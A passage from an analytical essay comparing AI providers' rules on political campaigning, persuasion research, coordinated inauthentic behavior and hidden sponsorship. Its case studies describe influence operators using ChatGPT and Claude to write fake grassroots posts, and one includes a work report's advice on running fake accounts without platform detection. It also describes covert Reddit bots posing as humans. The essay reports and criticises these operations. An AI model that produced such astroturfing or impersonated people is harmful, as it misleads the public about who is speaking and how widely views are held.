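| Accessibility, formatting, coding, cybersecurity, compliance and administration | Fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters or comments, deceptive synthetic media and other astroturfing |

Users may not connect campaign content to outside distribution tools either. The restrictions apply to everyone, including people with no official role in a campaign.

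Only the last entry in the right-hand column concerns deception. The others depend on whether a person delivers the message. A candidate may have ChatGPT draft a speech that ten million people will watch on television, but a campaign may not have it write a text to the neighbors of two hundred volunteers. This difference is better explained by the time each takes, since audience size can't account for it. A speech takes the speaker an evening and a text takes almost no time, so AI changes how many texts a campaign can send far more than how many speeches a candidate can give. OpenAI presents the limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI", which suggests that they are a precaution it may one day relax.

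The definition has gaps. It covers candidates, parties and ballot measures but not issues, so a group that publishes essays against nuclear power, unconnected to any vote, is apparently not campaigning. If the group writes to a minister about a nuclear bill, it may be lobbying, which OpenAI bans but doesn't define on the page. It is also unclear when a message becomes "scaled". Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish one Facebook post about a school board race is creating a campaign post, but calling that a scaled operation would be odd.

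OpenAI also relies partly on the campaigning ban to address the risk of AI persuasion, which it once covered in safety testing. Until April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, under which it tests new models for severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI then removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Testing could in principle have delayed the release of an unusually persuasive model, whereas a usage rule applies only after release and depends on OpenAI noticing violations.

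### Anthropic's move from advocacy to deception

Anthropic's policy was much the same at first and has since changed a lot. The June 2024 version forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also forbade lobbying, including campaigns to sway the public on specific legislation. Read literally, the policy barred a student from getting help with an op-ed in favor of bicycle lanes, and it made no exception for small audiences or honest authors.

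In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would drop this approach. Users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, the policy prohibited political uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting". A union could now have Claude write its leaflets and letters to legislators, as long as they were truthful and didn't target people individually.

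The 2025 text of Anthropic's policy barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". That rule lasted fourteen months and, as Rijo reported, is absent from the version that took effect on November 12, 2026. No equivalent appears elsewhere in the current policy. The elections section, formerly titled "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities", no longer mentions targeted campaign activities in its title. Anthropic describes most of the update as clarifying existing rules, but this change permits something that the old text did not.

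Other clauses limit how a campaign can target voters. The ban on tracking people without their consent applies if the campaign has Claude read a voter's old posts to find out what worries her. The rule against manipulative services applies to campaigns too. Targeting from ordinary records still seems to be allowed. A campaign with a list of names, ages and districts could probably have Claude write a different letter to each person on it.

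The current elections section also forbids automated calls or messages to voters or officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". A campaign may therefore send a hundred thousand automated messages if it doesn't hide that they are automated. OpenAI prohibits the same messages even if they are labelled as automated.

Anthropic now regards campaigning as legitimate enough to test whether its models will help with it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test of 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate requests include "creating campaign content", so a model that refused to write a leaflet would score lower. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In simulated conversations where a user built up an influence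 operation over several turns, the rates were 94% and 90% respectively. The lower scores make sense because many single steps of a covert campaign look like legitimate campaign work.

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard when Claude itself answers a voter, training it to help people reach their own conclusions rather than steer them. Few people seem to want steering. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. That figure is reassuring about ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about campaigns, which are more likely to build on Anthropic's developer platform than to chat in the app.

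### How well an openly labeled AI persuades

Both sets of rules rest on assumptions about what AI persuasion can do, and researchers have now measured it on a large scale. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers used 19 models, including some they had trained specifically to persuade, and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

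Training for persuasion raised the models' effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction told the model to supply as many facts and as much evidence as it could. When the researchers combined everything that worked, the average shift was about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A small open-weight model with the extra training did about as well as a much larger commercial one. This weakens the case for testing only the biggest new models before release, and a campaign could run without models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

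Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Nobody told one version of GPT-4o to lie, but only 62% of its claims were accurate when it was told to pack in information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion during real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same week. About two months before the American presidential election of 2024, 2,306 people talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The larger shift was roughly four times the estimated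 effect of video advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. In similar experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models mostly argued politely from policy and evidence, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

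Participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI, unlike the Reddit users whom other researchers had covertly tried to persuade, but they were persuaded anyway. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested labels directly in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, telling some that an AI had written it, some that a human had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone believed the labels.

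There are good reasons not to read these numbers as a forecast of election results. The researchers recruited people to complete a political conversation, but a real campaign has to get voters to start one, and most people will close the window. The other side's chatbot would also be arguing its case. The labels told participants that they were talking to a machine without naming a client behind it. Voters might well be warier of a chatbot that said it was working for the Trump or Harris campaign.

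Even with those caveats, the results are a problem for a rule that looks only for hidden identity. A party could put a chatbot on its own website, label it as an AI, and still mislead thousands of people about crime figures. Anthropic's ban on misleading political claims applies to such a chatbot. But a campaign manager who only asked for plenty of evidence may not know that a third of it is wrong, and Anthropic would have to check facts as well as accounts to find out. OpenAI avoids the problem by prohibiting public-facing campaign chatbots altogether, which also rules out accurate ones.

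I would not conclude from the experiments that persuasion by an AI is harmful in itself. If voters change their minds because a patient AI gave them true and relevant facts, that is close to the aim of civic education. The experiments do support a separate rule on accuracy, which a visible logo or an AI label can't replace.

### Messages for everyone, for a group and for one person

Targeting uses what a campaign learns from listening to the public to decide how to persuade it. For example, a mayoral candidate's staff might read public posts in aggregate and find that people complain about buses far more than about parking. They might then write three slogans about buses, test them on a sample of residents and put the best one on every poster in town. Politicians have done this with polls for decades. Everyone sees the same poster with the candidate's name on it, and a rival can answer it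 the next day. Anthropic's policy allows all of this. OpenAI allows the analysis and the brainstorming of slogans that someone will deliver, but the campaign would have to make its online ads without ChatGPT.

Next, the staff write one letter for pensioners about bus fares and another for students about night services. There is nothing wrong with telling people about the policy that affects them, but separate letters let the candidate promise cheap fares to one group and more services to the other without either noticing that the budget can't cover both. OpenAI prohibits such segmented messages even if a person checks every one, while Anthropic has no rule against them unless they mislead. OpenAI's Model Spec would let a model help with a letter that merely reflects pensioners' interests, so ChatGPT may comply with a request that OpenAI's usage policy doesn't permit the campaign to make.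 The Model Spec covers what a model should write and the usage policy covers what a customer may do with it, but a campaign worker could understandably take ChatGPT's help as permission.

At the last stage, the campaign writes to one woman about the bus she takes to her hospital appointments. The message is signed and every word may be true, but many people would still find it creepy. Opponents and journalists can ordinarily check open persuasion because they can read what a politician says. Only the recipient sees this message, so nobody else can correct it or compare it with what her neighbor received. The information that makes the message relevant to her would also let a less scrupulous campaign frighten her.

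The evidence that personal tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it added less than one point on average. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested GPT-4 messages on 8,587 people and found that messages tailored to their personal details were persuasive, but not significantly more so than untailored ones. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues, 2025) found that, in debates among 900 participants, GPT-4 with some basic facts about its opponent out-argued humans about 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as humans. The studies differ in format and the last is by far the smallest, so it is safer to assume that tailoring adds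 little for now. This makes Anthropic's decision to drop its targeting clause easier to defend on grounds of effectiveness, but it doesn't answer the objections about privacy and about promises that nobody else can see.

European law does more to address those objections than either provider's policy does. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 10, 2025, requires a political ad to carry a label that names its sponsor and points to further details, including how much the sponsor paid and whether the ad was targeted. Online, advertisers may target people only with personal data collected from them directly, and only if they have explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Even with that consent, advertisers may not use sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions for profiling. The rules apply whether a person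 or a model wrote the ad.

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply with rules they called unworkable. Their withdrawal has made open, paid persuasion harder there, including for small parties that relied on cheap online ads, but operations that run on fake accounts never bought labeled ads. Under EU law, a mayor's campaign in Lyon would need explicit consent from the woman on the hospital bus to advertise to her, even though Anthropic's policy no longer specifically forbids such ads.

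## Fake people and manufactured agreement

European law requires political advertisers to name a real sponsor, whereas the second supermarket's three hundred posts carry the names of customers who don't exist. Platforms fought this kind of deception for years before language models made it cheap, and AI providers have adopted the platforms' term for it, "coordinated inauthentic behavior".

### Facebook's phrase

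Facebook introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018. Nathaniel Gleicher (2018), who led the team that enforced the rule against it, explained the phrase in a video that December and listed takedowns going back to July. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek writes in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020) that the company had planned to say "coordinated inauthentic activity" but wanted to avoid the initials CIA.

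Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) described the targets as groups of accounts and pages that work together to mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. Meta has since rewritten the definition several times. The current version, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, covers "particularly sophisticated" deception by a network under common control. False identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic.

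Meta has also deleted two parts of the rule. An older version required operators to "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Without that condition, the rule can cover a network that sells face cream as easily as one that attacks a president. Meta also used to forbid using inauthentic accounts to deceive others about "the popularity of content". Those words are no longer in the general rule, but they remain in Meta's advertising standard, which is also called *Inauthentic Behavior*. The supermarket's invented shoppers would still break the general rule because their identities are false.

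### Unions, fans and pen names

Neither coordination nor a false name is wrong in itself. A union that asks ten thousand members to post the same demand for a pay rise at noon is coordinating them, but the members are real and presumably want the pay rise. In their research survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci and colleagues (2024) note that coordination is typical of thriving online communities and social movements as well as disinformation campaigns.

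Software can't easily tell authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, used a program that flags accounts which repeatedly share the same links within seconds of each other. It found an influence operation, but it also found media groups sharing their own news stories in nearly the same pattern. Animal rights activists who follow instructions from a mailing list would set it off too. Rogers and Righetti concluded that they couldn't tell which coordination was authentic without looking at who was behind the accounts. An AI provider has the same problem with a customer who wants fifty versions of one message. A union organizer might want them so that members can each pick one, while an astroturfer might want to post all fifty.

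False names have a long and mostly respectable history. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US Constitution as "Publius", three people sharing one invented name, which is the reverse of a sockpuppet network. Nearly everyone on Reddit uses an invented name, and other users know it. A dissident who writes under a pen name hides their identity but still truthfully tells readers that somebody holds the view.

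For reasons like these, some researchers want to drop the word "inauthentic". Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, prefer the term in their title, which they define as orchestrated activity by multiple accounts to make content more visible and deceive audiences. According to Giglietto's overview of recent research, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, they argue that manipulative intent is the real problem and that "inauthenticity" is a poor fit for pseudonymous platforms. The complaint is fair, but intent is harder to observe than a fake account, and people disagree about what counts as manipulation at least as much as about what counts as authentic.

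### Douek's criticism and Facebook's reply

Douek complained in 2020 that members of Congress were using Facebook's phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as if it were a technical category, when nobody knew what it meant. One case that showed the difficulty was Donald Trump's campaign rally in Tulsa that June. TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music had reserved tickets they didn't intend to use, so that the campaign would expect a bigger crowd. They swapped advice on getting phone numbers to sign up with false details, and deleted their videos after a day or two to conceal the plan. Many people thought this was funny, and Douek asked whether they would have laughed if conspiracy theorists had done the same to a Biden rally.

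Facebook's head of security replied that the stunt didn't meet the company's definition because it involved no fake accounts and didn't mislead users of the platform. He gave a similar answer about fourteen large, purportedly independent Facebook pages, whose accounts weren't fake either. The pages promoted the conservative site the Daily Wire by publishing the same articles at the same time with the same text. His answer is less convincing in this case, because people who saw the pages could easily have thought that fourteen separate groups had chosen those articles. Facebook admitted months later that the pages had broken its rules on branded content. The New York Times had reported that the company held back for fear of seeming biased against conservatives, which Facebook disputed.

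Douek also suspected that platforms applied their rules selectively, and later found more evidence with Camille François, who had proposed the distinction between actors, behavior and content. Their paper, *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (2021), compared the platforms' disclosures. None of the US-based campaigns that Facebook had announced appeared in Twitter's or Google's disclosures, even when reporters had confirmed that a campaign ran on several platforms. Google and Twitter disclosed takedowns of a large China-based network called Spamouflage, which was missing from Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior. Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. Twitter's archive, for example, included only operations that it could tie to a state. But outsiders could not check which explanation applied.

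The best reply to Douek is that requiring fake accounts makes the rule more objective than its name suggests. Whether an account's owner exists is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Facebook said it acted on behavior, not on who the actors were or what they said. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the company as saying it didn't go by content because operations reuse real people's posts and real people unwittingly share memes that operations made. A rule against content would therefore punish people who had been fooled. Unions also coordinate, so a rule against coordination would punish them too.

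Renée DiResta, who studied such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, defends the rule by pointing to the harm. In *Who has the power to define the truth?*, she argues that using fake accounts to create an appearance of consensus is covert manipulation, regardless of the content of any single post. The example there is a Pentagon campaign that used fake accounts to make claims about a Chinese vaccine to people in the Philippines.

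This reply deals with vagueness better than with selective enforcement. A company can apply a clear test to its enemies but not to its friends, and only the company sees the login records. The test also misses real people who act together under central direction. In September 2020, Twitter and Facebook acted against accounts associated with Turning Point Action, a conservative youth group that had organized supporters to post comments casting doubt on the election and playing down Covid-19. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, pointed out that campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post in coordination. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, reported takedowns under two further categories, brigading (a crowd piling on to a target) and mass reporting, so Meta no longer had to label every case "coordinated inauthentic behavior".

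### Three deceptions in Anthropic's clause

Anthropic mentions coordinated inauthentic behavior only in passing, as one of the things users may not build tools for. Its main clause on fake personas bans inventing people, accounts or organizations in order to mislead others about their "origin or attribution", about "how widely a view is held", or about whether they are talking to a human. Any one of these aims is enough to violate the clause. The words "in order to" mean that the clause doesn't cover most pen names, since a blogger who signs as "Nightowl" isn't trying to mislead anyone.

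The clause still prohibits some harmless tricks. In 1722 the sixteen-year-old Benjamin Franklin got letters into his brother's newspaper by writing as Silence Dogood, a middle-aged widow. He misled readers about the letters' origin, so on a literal reading, the clause would bar someone from using Claude to polish similar letters today. In its section on disinformation, Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from a similar rule, but Franklin didn't disclose that Dogood was fictional.

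If the second supermarket's three hundred customers were bots that also chatted with anyone who replied, they would mislead people in all the ways Anthropic lists. Labelling every profile "run by the supermarket" would let readers who check the profile discount the praise. But a platform that ranks topics by the number of posts would still push the chain's hashtag up, so people could still get a false impression of how popular the chain is.

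Suppose the chain still disguises where its message comes from but invents only one customer, a mother who says she has bought food for her four children there for ten years. One post hardly affects anyone's idea of what shoppers in general think, but a reader who trusts it is still relying on ten years of experience that the chain made up.

Removing the lie about being human changes the least. If the chain's staff write every post and reply by hand, readers end up with the same false beliefs about who is speaking and how many agree. Astroturfers worked this way for decades, and AI mainly saves them wages. The lie matters more when it is the only one. For example, a chain might run an official help account where a bot called Maria insists that she is a person. Customers aren't misled about who runs the account or what the public thinks, but they may confide in Maria, or feel sorry for her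 and drop a complaint.

False popularity probably does the most damage in politics, because people treat the number of supporters as evidence. If forty real people post about a policy and ten of them like it, support is 25%. If an operator adds fifty fake posts in favor, 60 of the 90 visible posts, or two thirds, support it. Apparent support rises even if nobody finds the fake posts persuasive. When fifty people reach the same opinion separately, a reader has some reason to take it seriously, but fifty posts from one operator are no more evidence than one.

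### Fifty tweets at a time

In the case that Anthropic labels GTG-54004, a single operator, a marketer in Kenya, had Claude write tweets fifty at a time and explicitly told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments, not a coordinated campaign. Many praised the energy secretary, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity tariffs, using hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 general election, and targeted the politician Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta.

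The operator had decided on the political message before opening Claude. The prompts supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and often draft tweets. Claude made the drafts sound more human, counted their characters and, in several sessions, packaged the batch with a tool for copying all fifty at once. Studies of how well AI persuades are of limited use here, because the operator already had its arguments and used Claude to make one campaign sound like fifty people.

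The same operator used the identical template for Kenyan retail brands under a marketing persona, "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer". The operator turned one promotional announcement into a series of apparently organic tweets, with a link in every fifth one. In a batch of fifty, ten tweets have links and the other forty help them pass as conversation.

Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement. It thought the political tweets were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but couldn't identify the organization responsible. The retail work suggests the motive was money rather than loyalty, since agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to push a client's message. Anthropic's clause covers the tweets about shops as well as those about tariffs, which makes sense because Anthropic saw the same instructions in both cases.

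Anthropic rated the operation Category One on the Breakout Scale and said that it failed to reach or influence any real people. An investigator can't know that, because someone who reads a tweet and scrolls on leaves no public trace. But the lack of visible engagement suggests that the campaign achieved very little. Anthropic found the operator after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offending on OpenAI's service, and then removed the account and the organization behind it.

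### Accurate news from invented Americans

The Kenyan operator's offense didn't depend on whether the tariff story was true. An operation that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon" shows this more clearly because it used accurate reporting from real newspapers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) attributes it to ChatGPT accounts that likely belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments in China.

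The team prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write short English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments claimed that data centers were driving up electricity demand and that ordinary households were paying for it. Some were about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future years. The team also had ChatGPT turn a regional newspaper's reporting on auction prices into comic strips. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the comments and images next to links to legitimate news stories.

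One of the team's work reports explained how to run fake accounts on Facebook. It recommended building believable personas from everyday life, starting with lifestyle posts and commentary, and having the accounts interact so the engagement looked organic. It also advised keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination.

In another part of the operation, the team posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. It had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the failures of US policy. If that had worked, a real person would have made sincere criticisms in response to demand the team had invented.

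A true article is true whoever links to it, but the team behind the posts about electricity hid its identity by posting as invented Americans. If the same links had come from an account labeled as a Chinese company working for a provincial government, readers would have wondered why a Chinese province cared about their electricity bills. Readers also can't check a supposed neighbor's comment about her rising bill the way they can check a newspaper story. OpenAI could ban the accounts without removing any true facts from the debate, since the newspapers' reporting stayed online.

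OpenAI found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Nearly three months later, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected inauthentic Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, thinks these accounts and the operation OpenAI examined may partly be the same network. A Clemson University researcher who reconstructed some of the activity found that it had essentially no audience. Yet politicians were already talking as if 200,000 Chinese accounts had manufactured the opposition to data centers. As DiResta points out, many Americans really do worry about electricity prices and water use.

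Exposing an operation can therefore create a false impression of public opinion too. The fake accounts made opposition to data centers look slightly larger than it was, and careless reports about them could make it look much smaller. (OpenAI, which needs data centers, has an interest of its own in how people read the case.)

### Fake reviews and AI influencers

American law is stricter about commercial deception. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule against fake reviews covers reviews by invented customers and by real people who never used the product. It also forbids businesses to exaggerate their influence for a commercial purpose by buying followers or views that they knew or should have known were fake. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. If a court counted each of the supermarket's three hundred posts separately, the maximum would be over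 $15 million.

The rule allows AI-written reviews if they report a real experience, so a customer can have ChatGPT write up an honest opinion of a toaster. It doesn't apply to politics, because the US Constitution protects political speech more strongly than advertising. This means the FTC rule doesn't protect people from invented citizens. An American marketer who copied the Kenyan template would risk a penalty under this rule for the posts about shops but not for those about electricity policy.

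AI influencers are newer and harder to classify. In 2025, 404 Media reported on Doublespeed, a startup funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It uses racks of real smartphones to run AI-generated social media accounts that promote clients' products. A hacker broke into its system that year, took control of more than a thousand phones, and gave 404 Media a list of over 400 TikTok accounts. About 200 were actively promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads.

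An artificial influencer doesn't have to deceive anybody. If the account says that the model is AI and that a cosmetics firm pays for the posts, the model is much like a cartoon mascot on a cereal box. The Doublespeed accounts without labels hid the advertiser and, in many cases, the fact that the person in the video wasn't real. Several of them promoting the same product would also make it look more popular. Running the accounts on separate phones helps them pass as separate people, which resembles the adversarial methods in Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior. Since that definition no longer requires an attempt to manipulate public debate, it could cover selling supplements this way.

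*Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* describes an interview in which the founders of Chaotic Good Projects, a music-promotion agency, cheerfully explained how they used sockpuppet accounts to manufacture enthusiasm for artists. One of them called this "trend simulation" and said his motto was "Everything on the internet is fake." Many fans were furious, especially about the Brooklyn band Geese, whose popularity they had thought was spontaneous. The motto is a poor defense, because simulated enthusiasm helps a band only when fans think it might be real.

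### The Zurich experiment

Researchers can have better motives than marketers for inventing people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with over 3.8 million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments. The researchers counted how often a comment earned a "delta", the symbol the original poster gives to someone who has changed or seriously challenged their view.

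404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one of the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, another as a trauma counselor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the software first read the original poster's Reddit history. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, it inferred traits such as gender, age, ethnicity and politics, and tailored the reply to them. These personalized comments had the highest success rate, at 18%. According to The Decoder, users didn't notice that the comments were AI-generated.

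That figure comes from real arguments on a public forum, unlike the results of the experiments with recruited participants. But the people involved had asked strangers to change their minds, so it is weak evidence about voters who hadn't. A delta can also mean that a view was challenged but not dropped. Because the accounts combined personal tailoring with made-up experiences, the figure doesn't show how persuasive an honest AI would have been.

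The researchers admitted that they had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the risk of AI manipulation was important enough to justify it. They also argued that telling people in advance would have spoiled a test of whether covert AI could persuade them, and added that humans had read each comment before posting it. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes the stated purpose of this review, "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published", and still objects strongly to the project. The review looked at the wrong thing, because a comment by an invented rape survivor can be polite and free of abuse, and its main fault is that no survivor wrote it.

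The moderators said they would have refused permission if the team had asked. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company announced formal legal demands. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers dropped the study after the backlash.

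By Anthropic's test, the accounts deceived people about their origin and about being human, but they weren't mainly meant to fake a consensus. An "AI" label might not have made them much less persuasive, since labels made no significant difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. But the label would have ruled out their personal stories, because an account that admits to being software can't also claim to have survived an assault. Anthropic's policy section on deceptive campaigns has no research exemption, so a team that repeated the study with Claude today would break the policy even with a university's approval.

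Researchers can do at least part of this work without deceiving a forum. 404 Media quotes the moderators as saying that they had helped more than a dozen research teams. The moderators found it acceptable that OpenAI had tested its models on an offline archive of r/changemyview. A model can write replies to old posts, and consenting participants can rate them against the human replies. This doesn't measure whether the original posters would have changed their minds, which is what the Zurich team wanted to know. Participants who agree beforehand to debate a partner who might or might not be human could help answer that question.

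Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried most about the forum itself. Gilbert wrote that members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people, and that the community might then be unable to serve its purpose. A survivor who tells a true story there now faces readers who wonder whether a bot wrote it.

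## Hidden sponsors and front organizations

The Zurich accounts misled Reddit users by posing as people who didn't exist. The second supermarket could mislead its shoppers without inventing anyone. It could delete its three hundred invented customers and pay thirty real food bloggers $500 each to praise its prices, on condition that they don't mention the money. Some of the bloggers may sincerely think the prices are fair, but readers will take the posts for thirty independent opinions because they won't know the supermarket paid for them.

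Hidden sponsorship means concealing who commissioned, paid for or controls a message. Unlike a fake persona, the speaker may be real, but the audience is misled about why they are speaking. A front organization does this on a larger scale, presenting itself as independent while someone else runs or funds it for their own purposes. Audiences use what they know about sponsors to decide how much weight to give a message. Someone who learns that a gas company paid for a study of gas heaters need not reject the study, but will probably read the methods more carefully.

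Keeping supporters' names secret can also protect people. A newspaper run by exiles may have donors whose relatives still live under the government it criticizes. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership lists, because members faced reprisals. Supporters in such danger have a much better reason for secrecy than a company that hides its role because readers would otherwise discount its message.

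### Anthropic's three clauses

Anthropic covers hidden sponsorship in the same section of its policy as fake personas. Users may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal" the sponsorship of content meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". Presenting a company's campaign as the work of a residents' group would misrepresent its sponsor. Concealment has to be intentional, so a blogger who forgets to label a post probably hasn't broken the rule. The clause has no exception for donors in danger, so the exiles' newspaper would have to rely on Anthropic's judgment.

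Another clause bars users from spreading content through fake or "ostensibly independent" outlets, websites or accounts to hide that it all comes from one place. Hiding a common source can make readers more confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose a reader gives a rumor a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a newspaper is three times as likely to print such a rumor if it is true as if it is false. One newspaper's report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Reports from three newspapers that each checked the story raise them to 27 to 4, or about 87%. If all three copied the story from one source, the reader should stay at 43%, but a reader who doesn't know they copied it will still reach 87%.

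The clause does not apply to honest repetition. A company that owns fifty local papers can print the same editorial in all of them, and a news agency can sell one story to hundreds of customers, as long as neither hides where the text came from.

Anthropic also forbids users to manipulate the material that search engines and AI systems use to answer questions. When someone asks a chatbot which supermarket is cheapest, it may search the web, read several pages and summarize them. If one supermarket has set up ten consumer-advice sites that all recommend it, the chatbot may report a consensus. The shopper sees only the summary and may never notice how alike the sites are, so the deception can work even if the sites have hardly any human readers.

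Companies may still write for search engines and chatbots. The clause applies to content that "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence", so the supermarket can publish a clear price list on its own website, hoping AI systems will quote it. OpenAI has no separate rules on sponsors, common sources or seeding. It relies on its general ban on deceit, which is broad enough to cover most of these practices but leaves customers less sure where the limit is.

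### What this means for public relations

The sponsorship clause covers business as well as politics. The members of a hospital committee choosing a scanner are decision-makers, and a company that wants people to think well of its prices is trying to influence public opinion. The clause therefore applies to public relations, an industry that has always tried to get other people to deliver its clients' messages.

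Most of the industry's daily work does not raise the problem of hidden sponsors. A press release carries the client's name. When an agency phones a journalist on behalf of a named client, readers may never hear about the call, but the journalist knows who is asking and decides what to print. The problem arises when the agency also supplies a seemingly independent speaker to deliver the message, for instance by setting up a "consumer alliance" whose only member is the client.

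Anonymous briefings are harder to judge. An agency might have Claude prepare notes for a call with a journalist who will quote its client as "a source close to the company". The client is deliberately concealing its role, so a literal reading of a rule against concealment would forbid this, though journalists accept such arrangements every day. Readers can at least tell from the phrase that the source has an interest. A workable test is whether the audience would wrongly believe the messenger was independent of the client.

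Anthropic would often struggle to apply any such test, because a request for an article against a sugar tax looks the same whether or not the newspaper will disclose who paid for it. Agencies that advertise covert influence are easier to catch. Anthropic also forbids marketing or selling deceptive campaigns as a service, so an agency that has Claude write a sales pitch for one breaks the policy even if no client buys.

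### Institutes with hidden owners

In the Burke Institute case, the operators hid who was behind the institute. Its website gave a street address in Israel, but OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts promoting it to Russia. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. But they left one in an article on the website, which called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", which is what Germans call a coalition of red, yellow and green parties.

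The institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and attached real academics' names to work they hadn't written. It credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science, perhaps because the professor and one of the real authors have similar names. The copied scholarship made the site look respectable, which helped the institute promote its own "sovereignty index", a ranking that favored Russia. In one report, the institute gave the United States the highest score in the world and then argued that President Trump had given away some of the country's autonomy on a visit to Beijing.

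Accounts with the institute's name and logo published some of the posts that ChatGPT wrote. Those accounts did speak for the institute, so a rule against fake personas would not cover them well. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia, and they may well have believed in the institute.

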